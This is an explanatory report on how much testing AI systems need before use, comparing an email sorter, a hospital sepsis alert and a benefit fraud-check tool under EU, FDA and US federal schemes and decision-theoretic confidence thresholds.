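# How Much Testing Is Enough: Imperfect AI Evaluations in Low-Risk and High-Risk Uses

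## What makes an AI evaluation sufficient

An AI evaluation is a test or study that produces evidence about how an AI system behaves. Developers evaluate systems before releasing them, buyers evaluate them before signing a contract, and regulators ask for the results. No evaluation covers everything a system might do in use, so anyone who approves a system relies on partial evidence. How much evidence is enough depends on what the system is for and what harm its mistakes could cause. Specialists broadly agree on this, but they have no settled way to determine how much is enough.

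NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), an outline from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, is one attempt to standardize the vocabulary. It defines evaluation broadly, as any documented judgement of how far a system meets a set of criteria. Testing is a form of evaluation that uses a fixed, repeatable procedure to measure a defined characteristic, such as how many questions in a set a system answers correctly. Verification checks a system against the specification its builders worked to. Validation checks it against the needs of a particular use, which requires knowing who will use it and where. A system can pass one and fail the other. For example, an email sorter may match its contract exactly but fail validation because the contract left out half the kinds of email the shop receives.

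Most evaluations of AI systems belong to one of four kinds:

- A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so that anyone can run the same test on different systems.
- In an expert review, people who know the field read a system's outputs and judge them.
- Adversarial testing, or red-teaming, is a deliberate attempt to make a system fail or misbehave.
- A field trial puts the system in front of real users, in or close to the setting where it will work.

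Different kinds of evaluation can give different results for the same system. In a pilot programme called ARIA, NIST (2025) tested chatbot applications with prewritten prompts, with red-teaming, and in sessions where people used them for ordinary purposes. Expert annotators labelled the conversations, the human testers filled in questionnaires, and NIST combined the results into risk scores with a maximum of 10. A meal-planning application scored 6.30 on the prewritten prompts, 3.39 under red-teaming and 2.80 in ordinary use. An application meant to discuss television series without giving away the plot showed the reverse order, scoring 2.29, 3.55 and 4.29. If ordinary use is what matters, a buyer who saw only the prewritten-prompt results would have worried too much about the meal planner and too little about the television guide. There were only eight prewritten prompts for the meal planner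 and three for the television guide, so part of the gap may be due to the choice of prompts.

### Why a test is always a sample

The ideal test would try every possible input, but *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) explains why nobody can run it. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The early model GPT-2 had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which allows roughly 50,000^20, or 10^94, different strings of twenty tokens (about fifteen words). That is far more than the roughly 10^80 particles in the observable universe. Nearly all of those strings are gibberish that no customer would send, but the sensible ones still outnumber any test set that a person could write or a computer could run.

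Testers can therefore draw cases from the inputs the system will ordinarily meet and count how often it fails, or they can search for failures where they expect to find them. Only the first approach estimates how often the system will fail in ordinary use. In *The Illusion of Evaluation*, a paper on testing AI products, Palia, Gully and Brooks (2026) of Microsoft summarise the difference as "discovery is not prevalence". A red team that breaks a system in 30 of 100 attempts has shown that the system can break, but not that 30 per cent of customers will see it happen, because customers do not use the system as a red team does.

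A clean test result is harder to interpret than a bad one, because a system that never misbehaves during a test may lack the tendency, or the test may have failed to bring it out. Small changes in the wording of a prompt can determine whether the behaviour appears. As Reuel and colleagues point out, behavioural tests can therefore give only a lower bound on a system's potential for harmful behaviour. They also note that whether an output is harmful may depend on context, so even a tester with unlimited time could not always say which outputs were harmful.

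NIST treats evaluation results as time-bound because an AI system's surroundings change, and some systems also change as they learn. A component that works well in a test may do worse when staff in a real office use it differently, and there are soon more combinations of components, users and situations than anyone has the budget to test.

### Assurance, intended use and stakes

A decision to use an AI system needs assurance, which is justified confidence that the system is acceptable for a stated use. A test score alone can't provide that confidence. It has to be built from evaluations and other evidence, such as a record of how the system performed elsewhere or a trial showing that the staff who check its outputs catch its errors.

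The "stated use" in that definition means the intended task, the users, the people the system affects, the inputs it will receive and the conditions in which it will run. "Answering questions about medicines" is too vague to be a stated use. A pharmacist looking up interactions and a parent asking about a child's fever at night may type the same words into the same system, but they will notice different things and act differently on the answer.

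The stakes of an AI use are how much harm an error can do, to whom, how often, and whether anyone can undo it. Srivastava (2026) stresses in *R-BED* that an error and a harm are separate events, since someone may catch an error in time and a system can also do harm while working as intended. This report uses "high-stakes" as an ordinary description, whereas "high-risk" is a legal class defined by rules in the EU AI Act. Three systems show how far the stakes can vary.

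A furniture retailer uses a tool to assign customer emails, on topics such as late deliveries, missing screws and refunds, to teams whose staff answer them. If the tool picks the wrong team, the person who opens the email forwards it, and the customer waits perhaps a day longer. Almost every error is small, and the staff can notice and correct it.

A hospital uses software to warn staff about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs. A patient with sepsis can deteriorate within hours. The software calculates a risk score from vital signs, laboratory results and other entries in the patient's record. If the score is above a set level, the software alerts a nurse or doctor, who examines the patient and decides about treatment. If the software misses a case, treatment may come too late. False alarms also do harm because they take staff away from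 other patients, can lead to unnecessary antibiotics and, if there are too many, may cause staff to stop responding.

A public agency uses a tool to select benefit applications for fraud checks. The tool uses the application form and the agency's existing records on the applicant to produce a score or a shortlist. A caseworker investigates the selected applicants, asks them for documents and may withhold payment in the meantime. A wrong selection puts an honest applicant under suspicion and can leave a household without enough money for rent. If the tool wrongly selects people from one group more often, such as people born abroad, it may be discriminatory, and no applicant can see that pattern from their own case. When the tool misses a fraud, the public loses money.

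### Evidence, claim and decision

Suppose the supplier tested the furniture retailer's email tool on 1,000 emails from customers of similar shops, and the tool sent 960 to the right team. Before switching it on, the retailer only needs evidence that most emails will reach the right team and that staff will soon redirect the others. If the test emails resemble the retailer's own, the test provides most of that evidence.

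Six months later the retailer considers letting the same tool close every email it labels "no reply needed" without anyone reading it. The test report was sufficient for the earlier use, and nobody has found a fault in it, but it is not sufficient for this one. The retailer now needs to know that very few emails with that label need a reply, and that a message about a bookcase falling on a child will not be given it. The figure of 960 is almost no evidence of either, because the test counted every mistake alike and the sample may not have included any emails about injuries.

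Whether testing is sufficient therefore depends on how well the evidence supports a claim and how well that claim supports a decision. Palia and colleagues describe a chain from a risk to a test, its results, a claim and finally a decision, and they insist that each step needs its own argument. They also show that decisions differ in the kind of evidence they need, as well as the amount. One verified case of a model giving usable help with building a chemical weapon is enough to justify restricting access to that model, even if its owner doesn't know how often this happens. Choosing between two versions of a product requires comparing them under matched conditions. Releasing a product to its intended users may require tests of what actually happened, such as whether a customer received the refund a chatbot announced, along with expert review, technical controls and monitoring.

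Palia and colleagues advise writing down the decision and the exact claim it depends on before designing any test. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) draws a similar lesson from automated driving, that the amount of data matters less than people often suppose if nobody designed the measurements to support the claim. Neither work proves that organisations make better decisions this way. Palia and colleagues reason from professional experience and twelve illustrative products, and they call the effect of their method an empirical question.

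For the same reason, a good score on a public benchmark seldom settles whether a system will meet a particular buyer's needs. The people who built the benchmark were probably testing a different claim from the one the buyer cares about. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) draws on an extensive literature and concludes that benchmarks are an incomplete and unreliable basis for judging whether a system is safe to deploy.

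### An open question

Even if sufficiency depends on the decision, no rule specifies what evidence each use requires. Reuel and colleagues expect that systems making decisions in high-stakes settings will need evaluations that give more confidence than other applications do, but "it is unclear how to determine the required level of rigor" for each use. They also ask how to measure an evaluation's thoroughness and how to find its blind spots, which suggests why the required level is hard to determine. Rigour currently has no unit, so asking for twice as much of it from a sepsis alert as from an email sorter means little.

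EU law also limits how much testing regulators can require, because it forbids burdens out of proportion to their purpose. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) reports on workshops that the European Commission's AI Office held on this point. It finds no clear, scientifically grounded method for deciding when requiring an evaluation is proportionate, and suggests starting with cheap tests and moving to more expensive ones when the results are inconclusive or worrying. This approach makes good sense for the paper's subject, dangerous capabilities in general-purpose models. A model that cannot find a software flaw even with strong hints is unlikely to find one without them, so a cheap test can end the inquiry. For a sepsis alert, the results have the opposite implication, because failing a cheap test is a reason to stop and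 passing one only justifies a harder test.

A more general answer comes from Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *The AI Evaluability Gap*. They write Conf(D | E) for the confidence, between 0 and 1, that a decision D is warranted given the evidence E, and τ(D) for the threshold which that decision has to clear. An organisation should act only if

Conf(D | E) > τ(D).

The threshold rises with the stakes and with how much worse one kind of mistake would be than the other, and the organisation must set it in advance. Confidence here means a finding that the evidence meets a standard, as in "beyond reasonable doubt", rather than the probability that the system is safe. It should also be calibrated, so that decisions made with 90 per cent confidence turn out right about nine times in ten. When the evidence falls short, the organisation can collect more, postpone the decision or add controls.

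Srivastava and Sah's main example is two hypothetical hospitals that run the same diagnostic system, which is 94 per cent accurate on each hospital's past patient records. Hospital A introduced the system through a randomised rollout, which lets it compare results with the previous standard of care. It also logs the cases where clinicians override the system, watches for drift over time and keeps records that an outsider could audit. At Hospital B, clinicians use the system where they find it helpful. The hospital has no comparison group and no systematic record of overrides, and the accuracy figure is its only evidence. Srivastava and Sah conclude that only Hospital A can defend a high-confidence decision to deploy the system.

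The example is a good argument against deciding whether to use a system from its accuracy figure alone. Hospital B knows how often the system was right about past patients, but not whether using it helps patients. The same 94 per cent accuracy might be enough for a less demanding use, such as picking old cases for a teaching collection. But the conclusion about Hospital A is slightly hasty. A randomised rollout can also show that the system makes no difference or makes things worse, in which case the careful records support switching it off. The only certainty is that Hospital A has a way to find out whether the system helps. The paper acknowledges this elsewhere, stating that its framework does not determine whether a system is safe.

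The inequality makes the problem raised by Reuel and colleagues clearer but does not solve it. Srivastava and Sah set no thresholds and do not explain how to combine evidence about safety, fairness and reliability into one level of confidence. They describe the framework as conceptual and not empirically validated. In November 2026, Palia and colleagues still listed what counts as sufficient evidence for different decisions as a question for future research. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft released for comment in August, offers organisations a four-stage method for building assessments around their own objectives. Using this method, the hospital, the retailer and the benefits agency would each develop a different test, and each would have to justify its own threshold.

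## Describing the use and judging its stakes

Judging the stakes of an AI system starts with a written description of its use, because "an AI triage tool" could mean software that sorts a clinic's mail or software that decides which patient a doctor sees first.

### Writing down the use

In the EU AI Act, a system's "intended purpose" is the use the provider intends, including its context and conditions, as described in the provider's instructions, advertising and technical documents. A provider is, roughly, whoever develops a system and puts it on the market, and a deployer is an organisation that uses one. Providers should leave no ambiguity about the intended purpose, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which came out for consultation on 19 May 2026.

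A buyer also needs its own, narrower description of the use, because the supplier does not know the buyer's staffing, customers or backlog. The seven entries in this table cover most of what the stakes depend on. The volumes are invented.

| | Furniture emails | Sepsis alert | Benefit fraud checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Assign each email to a team | Score each patient's risk and alert staff above a set level | Score applications and shortlist some for checks |
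| Inputs | Customer emails | Vital signs, laboratory results, record entries | Application form and the agency's records |
| Users | Customer service staff | Nurses and doctors | Caseworkers |
| Affected people | Customers | All monitored patients, including those who never trigger an alert | Applicants and their households |
| How far the output drives the decision | Settles the team, not the reply | Prompts an examination; staff choose the treatment | Settles who faces a check; a caseworker decides the outcome |
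| Volume | 2,000 emails a week | 400 patients at a time | 300,000 applications a year |
| Reversibility | Staff forward the email within a day | Often none after a missed case | The agency can repay money but cannot undo an eviction |

The fifth row is the easiest to get wrong. A hospital where a clinician checks every sepsis alert may conclude that the software only advises. But no alert prompts anyone to check the patients whose scores stay low. If the nurses have come to rely on the software, its output may determine which patients get checked. It helps to fill in that row twice, once for the cases the system flags and once for the cases it doesn't.

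*EnterpriseVal* (Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid, 2026), a method for evaluating generative AI in companies, includes human reviewers in its description of a system. The description covers the model, its prompts, data sources, tools and technical guardrails, as well as who checks its work and at what points. All of this stays fixed during the test, and any later change is a reason to evaluate again. Two deployments of the same model with different review arrangements therefore count as different systems. Repeating the evaluation after every prompt edit would be excessive for the furniture retailer, but the rule makes sense for the hospital, where halving a ward's night staff changes how its sepsis alert works even if the software stays the same.

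### The EU's two routes to "high-risk"

A system can be high-risk under Article 6 of the AI Act by one of two routes. The product route applies to AI that is itself a product covered by certain EU safety laws, such as those on medical devices, lifts and toys, or that is a safety component of such a product. The law must also require an outside body to assess the product before sale. In some cases a manufacturer can avoid that assessment by following official standards, but the European Commission still classes the AI system as high-risk.

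A safety component is a part whose purpose is to prevent or reduce danger, or whose failure would endanger people or property. The European Commission illustrates the second half of the definition with a gas heater. Software that makes combustion more efficient has no safety purpose, but it is a safety component if its failure could produce carbon monoxide. Software that schedules the heating around a household's habits is not a safety component, because the worst result of its failure is a cold room or a higher bill.

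The other route to high-risk status is Annex III, a list of specific uses in eight areas, including employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services. A use not on the list cannot be high-risk by this route, however harmful it is. Adding a human reviewer does not take a system off the list, because the European Commission classifies systems by purpose and treats human oversight as one of the duties that follow from the classification.

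A provider can still exempt a system on the Annex III list if it fits at least one of four conditions in Article 6(3):

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as filing scanned documents into fixed folders or finding duplicates.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished, for instance by making the wording of a decision clearer without changing the outcome.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, such as a teacher's inconsistent grading, and does not replace or influence the earlier judgement without proper human review.
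- It prepares for an assessment without evaluating the case, for example by finding the legal provisions that a caseworker will need.

The European Commission reads these conditions narrowly. It counts sorting school applications by the grade applied for as a narrow procedural task, but not labelling documents "useful" or "less useful", or scoring or ranking them, because labels and scores shape the judgement that follows. A system cannot be exempt if it profiles people, which means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or likely behaviour.

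The benefits tool is high-risk on this reading. The European Commission gives a very similar example, a system that flags benefit applications for possible fraud before a caseworker takes over. The flag can expose an applicant to scrutiny, delay or suspension, so it influences access to the benefit even though a person makes the final decision. A tool that scores applicants on how likely they are to commit fraud also profiles them, which rules out all four exemptions. Software that only determines which office should handle an application is outside the listed use.

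The furniture retailer's tool needs no exemption, because the exemptions apply only to uses on the Annex III list, and customer service for a furniture shop is not on it. The retailer therefore does not have to show that sorting incoming messages is a narrow procedural task.

The sepsis alert almost certainly falls under the product route. The draft guidelines do not discuss sepsis alerts, but EU law generally treats software that informs diagnosis or treatment as a medical device that needs an outside assessment. If the alert did not qualify as a medical device, Annex III could still apply. It includes systems that set priorities among emergency patients, and the European Commission applies that entry to triage software that is not a medical device.

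None of the duties for high-risk systems applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems on the Annex III list and to 2 August 2028 for the product route. It did so partly because harmonised standards, the technical standards that providers can follow to show compliance, were late. Only one had been published by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's regularly updated timeline, *AI Act* (2025). Systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until someone significantly changes their design, but the European Commission gives 2 August 2030 as the final date for systems meant for public authorities. A benefits agency with an older fraud tool may therefore have more than three years before the duties apply to it.

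The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority. The Commission appears not to have published a final version by early December 2026, though Secure Privacy, a compliance software company, reports that it plans to adopt one by the end of the year. The draft predates the July amendment, which changed the definition of a safety component. Under the new wording, a component has a "safety function" only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce danger, which is close to what the draft already said. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*, an entry in a database of policy changes, lists a new Article 6(1a) among the provisions that will narrow the definition further from August 2028.

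### Influence and consequence in two US schemes

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) grades an AI model's risk by two factors. Its January 2025 draft, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making for Drug and Biological Products*, covers models whose results help to show that a medicine is safe, effective or well made. The first factor, "model influence", is how much the model's output counts relative to the other evidence. The second, "decision consequence", is how serious the result of a wrong decision would be. Together they determine the model's risk, which determines how much evidence the company should produce.

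In one of the FDA's examples, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, and trial participants normally stay under observation for 24 hours after a dose. The company wants to use a model to pick out low-risk participants who can go home. The decision would rest on the model alone and a mistake could kill a participant, so the model's influence and the consequence of an error are both high. In another example, a model checks how full the vials of an injectable drug are. The wrong volume could harm a patient, but the manufacturer also measures sample vials by other means, so the model has less influence.

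Grading the risk is the third of seven steps. The company first states the question it wants to answer, defines the model's role in answering it, and then grades the risk. Next it plans how to show that the model's output is credible, carries out the plan, and documents the results, including any departures from the plan. Finally, it decides whether the model is adequate for its role. If it isn't, the company can collect more evidence about the model, or give the model less influence by relying more on other evidence.

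The FDA draft covers none of the three recurring examples because none is a decision about a drug. It would cover the sepsis model if a drug company used the same scores to choose trial participants and submitted the results to the FDA. The two questions are still useful for decisions the draft doesn't cover. For the sepsis alert, the consequence is high in every case, and the influence depends on how often nurses examine patients without waiting for an alert.

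US federal agencies classify their own uses of AI under Memorandum M-25-21, which the Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. A use is "high-impact" if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision or action that significantly affects such things as people's rights or safety. The agency must test a high-impact system before use, assess its impact, monitor it, train the people who oversee it and offer affected people a way to appeal. The memorandum lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including medical diagnosis and patient risk assessment, but an agency can rebut the presumption in writing.

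A sepsis alert in a federal veterans' hospital would therefore start out as high-impact, while the same alert in a private hospital would be outside the rule, as is the furniture retailer. If a federal agency ran the benefits tool, it could argue that the caseworker's investigation, rather than the shortlist, is the principal basis for stopping a payment. That argument is weak if payments stop during the investigation, because then being selected costs the applicant money. But the phrase "principal basis" leaves room for the argument, whereas the Commission tries to rule it out in its draft.

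### A matrix that averages

Ali and colleagues turn the same two ideas into a formula. They grade autonomy from A0, for a system that only answers questions, through A1, for drafting that a person edits, and A2, for looking things up and checking rules, to A3, for an agent that works through several steps with human checkpoints, and A4, for a system that acts by itself while people review the results afterwards. Consequence runs from C1, internal and reversible, to C4, which means regulatory, customer or financial harm. With *a* and *c* for the two numbers, the required intensity of evaluation is

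E = (a + c) / 2, rounded up.

At E1, graders check at least 100 units of output, such as sentences. E2 adds confidence intervals, repeated runs and checks on whether graders agree. E3 adds logs of each step, a limit on the cost of each success, and a test of whether the system succeeds every time in at least four attempts. Only E4 requires adversarial tests, independent validation and monitoring during use.

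Averaging hides severe consequences. A question-answering system with the worst consequence grade scores (0 + 4) / 2 = 2, the same intensity as a rule-checking tool whose errors are internal and reversible. A system that acts alone on trivial internal matters scores (4 + 1) / 2 = 2.5, which rounds up to 3, so it would face more testing than the question-answering system. At consequence C4, a system reaches E4 only if its autonomy is A3 or higher, so a tool that answers questions or drafts text never needs independent validation, however serious its errors could be.

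Ali and colleagues argue that the formula protects against under-testing a high-consequence assistant on the grounds that it "only drafts". They are partly right, since moving from C1 to C4 raises a drafting tool from E1 to E3. A simple fix would be a floor that keeps intensity from falling below the consequence grade, though this would require more testing. In their pilot at a global bank, for example, the floor would move a tool that drafts credit memos, graded A1 and C3, from E2 to E3.

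The same paper requires a system to clear a separate threshold on every measure before it is accepted, rather than averaging the scores, because a bank should not let a good score on one measure make up for a bad score on another. That reasoning seems to apply to deciding how much to test as well. The pilot cannot settle the question because it recorded no sample sizes or confidence intervals and did not compare different intensities of testing.

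### Where the grades disagree

The next table compares the three examples. The matrix is meant for generative AI in companies, so applying it to a sepsis score or a fraud score goes beyond its intended use, and another reader might choose different autonomy grades.

| | EU AI Act | US federal rule | Ali and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furniture emails | Not high-risk | Not covered | A4, C1: E3 |
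| Sepsis alert | Almost certainly high-risk, as a medical device | Presumed high-impact in a federal hospital | A2, C4: E3 |
| Benefit fraud checks | High-risk, on the Annex III list | Probably high-impact in a federal agency | A2, C4: E3 |

The matrix gives all three the same grade. The email tool gets A4, even though its mistakes are harmless, because it moves messages without anyone approving each move. If the hospital described its alert as only answering a question about a patient, the alert would drop to E2, below the email tool. The formula is a poor guide here because a sepsis alert needs more rigorous testing than a furniture shop's email sorter, but its separate grades for autonomy and consequence are still worth recording.

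The frameworks disagree more deeply about how human review should affect the grade. Under the FDA draft, the US federal rule and the matrix, a system can get a lower grade if the decision relies more on people or other evidence. Under the EU's list, a reviewer matters only if the system's task is minor enough to fit an exemption. The EU's approach guards against a common excuse, because an organisation can add a reviewer on paper without giving that person time to disagree. But a hospital or agency with excellent review gets no credit for it in the classification.

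### How grading goes wrong

All four schemes grade the kind of decision and leave out the number of people it reaches. Ali and colleagues do count volume, but only in a separate financial model, where the expected yearly loss from errors is roughly

number of tasks × error rate × share of errors that reviewers miss × loss per error.

Suppose the benefits tool wrongly selects 4 per cent of 300,000 applications, and caseworkers catch nine out of ten of those mistakes before they withhold any money. The agency still wrongly withholds payment from 300,000 × 0.04 × 0.1 = 1,200 households. The other 10,800 households only have to send in some documents. Each request does little harm, but at three hours per household the requests add up to 32,400 hours of unpaid work a year, which an agency would overlook if it graded the harm of a single request.

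Volume is also hard for any one buyer to see. If a supplier sells the email tool to 200 shops, each shop sees only its own delays. If the tool regularly misreads emails in one language, customers who write in that language would wait longer at every shop, but each shop might have too few of them to notice.

An old grade can't be relied on once a system is reused for a new purpose. Suppose a town council buys the retailer's email tool and uses it to send benefit applications to the right office. That use is still outside the Annex III list. A year later, a manager has the tool pick out applications that look suspicious, and the use is now high-risk although the software has barely changed. As the European Commission points out, changing the purpose may also give the council the legal duties of a provider under Article 25 of the Act. The council probably didn't plan for some of these duties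 when it bought an email sorter.

Splitting a system into modules can make a serious decision look like a series of clerical steps. One module might copy an applicant's income from the form, another compare it with tax records, and a third put applications with a mismatch in a separate queue. Together, the modules select people for investigation. The European Commission would treat linked modules as one system if their joint output materially influences an individual decision, and it applies the same rule to AI agents that work together. A procedural module can keep its exemption only if it is genuinely separable and does not contribute to that decision. The buyer should therefore describe the whole chain, from the first input to the person affected, before grading any part of it.

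The stakes of a general chatbot are harder to judge because users choose what to use it for. A person can ask the same chatbot to shorten a letter, judge a child's fever or help them cope with despair. If a provider presents a system as suitable for almost anything, without consistently excluding high-risk uses, the European Commission counts those uses as part of the system's intended purpose, especially where they are foreseeable. Excluding a use in the terms of service does not help a provider whose advertising encourages that use.

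That rule only helps if the use counts as high-risk. The European Commission counts a chatbot that judges the urgency of messages to an emergency mental health service as high-risk. Everyday medical advice and emotional support from a general chatbot are not on the Annex III list, and whether medical device law applies depends largely on whether the manufacturer intends a medical purpose. The list's entry for emotion recognition requires biometric data, such as a face or a way of typing, and the Commission does not count the content of typed text as biometric data. A chatbot that infers from someone's messages that they are desperate may therefore be in no high-risk class. The averaging matrix also can't rate such a chatbot above E2, because it treats answering questions as the lowest grade of autonomy.

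### Fixed tiers or case-by-case grading

Critics of the AI Act object that its tiers are rigid. In *Taking AI Risks Seriously* (2023), Claudio Novelli and colleagues argue that the Act should grade concrete scenarios instead of whole fields of application. They would judge each scenario by its hazard, who is exposed to it and how vulnerable those people are, an approach they take from climate science. This assessment might catch uses that a list can miss, such as a chatbot that gives emotional support. Fixed definitions can also cover too much. According to the preamble to the European Union's amending regulation, the old definition of a safety component risked classifying systems as high-risk without good reason.

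The European Commission reviews the list every year and can add or remove uses, subject to conditions in the Act, but the list changes slowly. A provider can exempt a listed system if the system fits any one of the four conditions, without having to show that it is harmless. The Commission confirms that no separate assessment of the remaining risk follows.

Another objection is that providers classify their own systems, and a lower class saves them money. A provider that claims an exemption must, however, document its reasons before sale and register the system in a public EU database. Authorities can also reclassify the system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules. But a provider that concludes its system was never on the list doesn't have to register it, so a regulator may not learn that there was a judgement to question. US agencies also grade their own uses, so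 the problem isn't limited to fixed tiers.

Some exemptions also depend on what people do after the sale. The European Commission would exempt software that summarises medical reports for a caseworker deciding on healthcare benefits, provided the caseworker reviews the relevant information in the reports. But busy offices buy summarising software so that their staff can read less. If caseworkers stop opening the reports, the reason for the exemption no longer holds, and a diagnosis missing from the summary may also be missing from the decision. The provider classified the software before selling it and may never learn that caseworkers have stopped reading the reports.

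The case for fixed tiers is that case-by-case grading is less predictable. The Act's classes have the same effect in every member state, and a supplier can estimate its duties before building anything. If every buyer graded each use afresh, two hospitals could grade the same sepsis alert differently, and the supplier would have to prepare evidence for both grades. Ali and colleagues accept a version of this problem, acknowledging that their thresholds are specific to each firm and that scores are not comparable between firms. Case-by-case grading doesn't remove self-interest either, because the organisation that wants to use the system usually grades it.

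The tiers are less predictable than they may seem, since the EU has already had to rewrite one central definition and needs long guidelines to explain the rest. Still, a class that applies to everyone is harder to argue down than a grade a company gives itself. A buyer can treat the legal class as a minimum and raise its own grade where the written description calls for it. The furniture retailer would have to do so before letting its tool close emails that nobody has read. One of those emails might report that a bookcase had fallen on a child, yet the tool would still not be high-risk under the Act.

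## Deciding how much confidence is required

The more serious a mistake would be, the more confident people need to be before they accept a claim. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued this in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), using two examples from factory inspection. An inspector should be highly confident before certifying that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, but needs much less confidence to accept a batch of belt buckles on the basis of a sample.

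Evidence never completely proves a scientific hypothesis, so anyone who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner held that this decision depends on how morally bad a mistake would be. He concluded that scientists make value judgements as part of doing science. They do so even when they follow a convention such as the 5 per cent significance level, because someone had to decide that this level was strict enough.

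### Can testers leave the judgement to others?

The main objection is that scientists only have to report how probable a claim is, and others can decide whether that is probable enough. *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (Jeffrey, 1956) supports this objection with the example of a polio vaccine. A laboratory finds no active virus in a sample, so the whole batch is probably safe. That probability might be high enough to vaccinate pet monkeys but too low to vaccinate children. The laboratory may not know who will receive the vaccine, so it can't choose a threshold that suits every use.

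Rudner had already considered this objection. He replied that a scientist who reports a probability of *p* has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is *p*, and so has still judged the evidence for that hypothesis to be strong enough.

The reply is not fully convincing as logic, since a scientist can report a probability without treating it as settled, or give a range. But it describes testing in practice quite well. Before a tester can report any failure rate, someone has to decide whether a half-right answer is a failure, whether to discard an odd result and when to stop checking the graders' work. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele accepts that critics were right about Rudner's argument but defends its conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers.

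Value judgements can matter even when nobody is about to deploy a model. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) discusses a research challenge in which models predicted people's life outcomes poorly. If researchers wrongly concluded that such outcomes are hard to predict, governments might miss a chance to target help better. If they wrongly concluded the opposite, governments might rely too much on algorithms and harm the people they meant to help.

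Jeffrey's advice is still the better starting point for AI suppliers. If the supplier reports that the furniture retailer's email tool sent 960 of 1,000 emails to the right team, the retailer can apply one threshold to routing emails and a stricter one to closing them unread. If the supplier reports only that the tool "passed", the retailer can't tell what threshold the supplier used. The supplier should also disclose how it defined and counted failures, because those choices affect the figure.

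### The simplest rule

Suppose a tool is either sound or unsound, and *p* is the probability that it is sound. A sound tool brings a benefit B and an unsound one causes a loss L, both compared with carrying on without the tool. The expected value of deploying it is

pB − (1 − p)L,

and the expected value of not deploying it is zero. Deploying is therefore better if pB > (1 − p)L, which rearranges to

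p > L / (L + B).

If L equals B, the required confidence is 50 per cent. It rises to 90 per cent if L is nine times B, and to 99 per cent if L is 99 times B.

The rule follows from the principle Jeffrey uses, which is to choose the action with the highest expected value. He imagines someone who thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the ice on a lake will hold. If falling in would be as bad as an afternoon's skating would be good, the required confidence is 50 per cent and the person should skate. If falling in would be nine times as bad, the required confidence is 90 per cent and the person should stay on the shore.

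The rule is one way to set the threshold that Srivastava and Sah leave open, although their measure of confidence is not a probability. The rule also requires a definition of "sound". For the sepsis alert, the hospital might call the software sound if it misses no more than a stated share of patients with sepsis.

The value of *p* depends on both the test result and what people had reason to believe before the test. Suppose a chatbot seems equally likely to produce a harmful answer once in 1,000 uses or once in 2,000, and only the lower rate counts as sound. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that 520 trials without a harmful answer are 0.77 times as likely at the higher rate as at the lower one. That result raises the probability that the chatbot is sound from 50 per cent to only about 56 per cent. A single harmful answer in the 520 trials would lower it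 to about 39 per cent. Raising it to 99 per cent would take about 9,200 trials in a row without a harmful answer, which even a sound chatbot would manage only about once in a hundred attempts.

### What the rule leaves out

The rule adds up gains and losses regardless of who receives them. Suppose a sound fraud-checking tool would save the benefits agency €900,000 a year, and an unsound one would cost households whose benefits were wrongly suspended €600,000. The rule then requires only 40 per cent confidence that the tool is sound. Households might reasonably object to a gamble that the agency finds attractive, because they would bear the losses while the agency got the savings. The calculation also assumes that every loss can be given a monetary value, which is doubtful for some harms to fundamental rights.

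The rule also doesn't distinguish reversible losses from irreversible ones. If the email tool performs badly, the retailer can switch it off after a day and the loss stops growing. After a death or an eviction, switching the software off doesn't repair the harm. The formula doesn't count the value of waiting, which keeps the choice open.

Waiting can also do harm, even though the formula gives not deploying a value of zero. If a hospital's staff currently miss many cases of sepsis, patients may die while the hospital waits for better evidence about the alert. The deaths that a sound alert would prevent should be counted in its benefit, B. If a sound alert would prevent ten deaths a year and an unsound one would cause ten, the required confidence is 50 per cent, the same as for a tool that could save or waste ten hours of office work.

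This result shows that the required confidence depends on the ratio of L to B, not on their size. It seems to contradict Rudner but doesn't, because high stakes still raise the required confidence when the possible loss is large compared with the possible benefit.

High stakes also make it worth collecting more evidence. The rule leaves out this option because it compares only deploying now with not deploying at all. Suppose L and B both equal S, and the tool has an 80 per cent probability of being sound. Deploying it immediately has an expected value of 0.8S − 0.2S = 0.6S. If a trial costing C would reveal for certain whether the tool is sound, the organisation could run the trial first and deploy only a sound tool, which has an expected value of 0.8S − C. The trial is worth its cost if C is less than 0.2S.

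If the trial costs €10,000, it is worthwhile only when S is more than €50,000. A furniture retailer with €5,000 at stake should therefore skip it, while a hospital with €5 million at stake should run it, although both have met the same 50 per cent threshold. Real trials are worth less than this one because they are less informative and delay access to a tool that may be useful, but the difference is usually too small to change the conclusion for the hospital.

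### Three ways to demand more

"We need more confidence" can refer to three different requirements:

- **A lower tolerated failure rate.** The hospital might accept an alert that misses 5 per cent of sepsis cases, or insist on 1 per cent.
- **A higher confidence level.** A test procedure with a 95 per cent confidence level passes a system whose failure rate is above the tolerated one at most 5 times in 100. At 99 per cent, it does so at most once in 100.
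- **More independent or more realistic evidence.** The hospital might ask for a test by people with no stake in the sale, or on its own patients.

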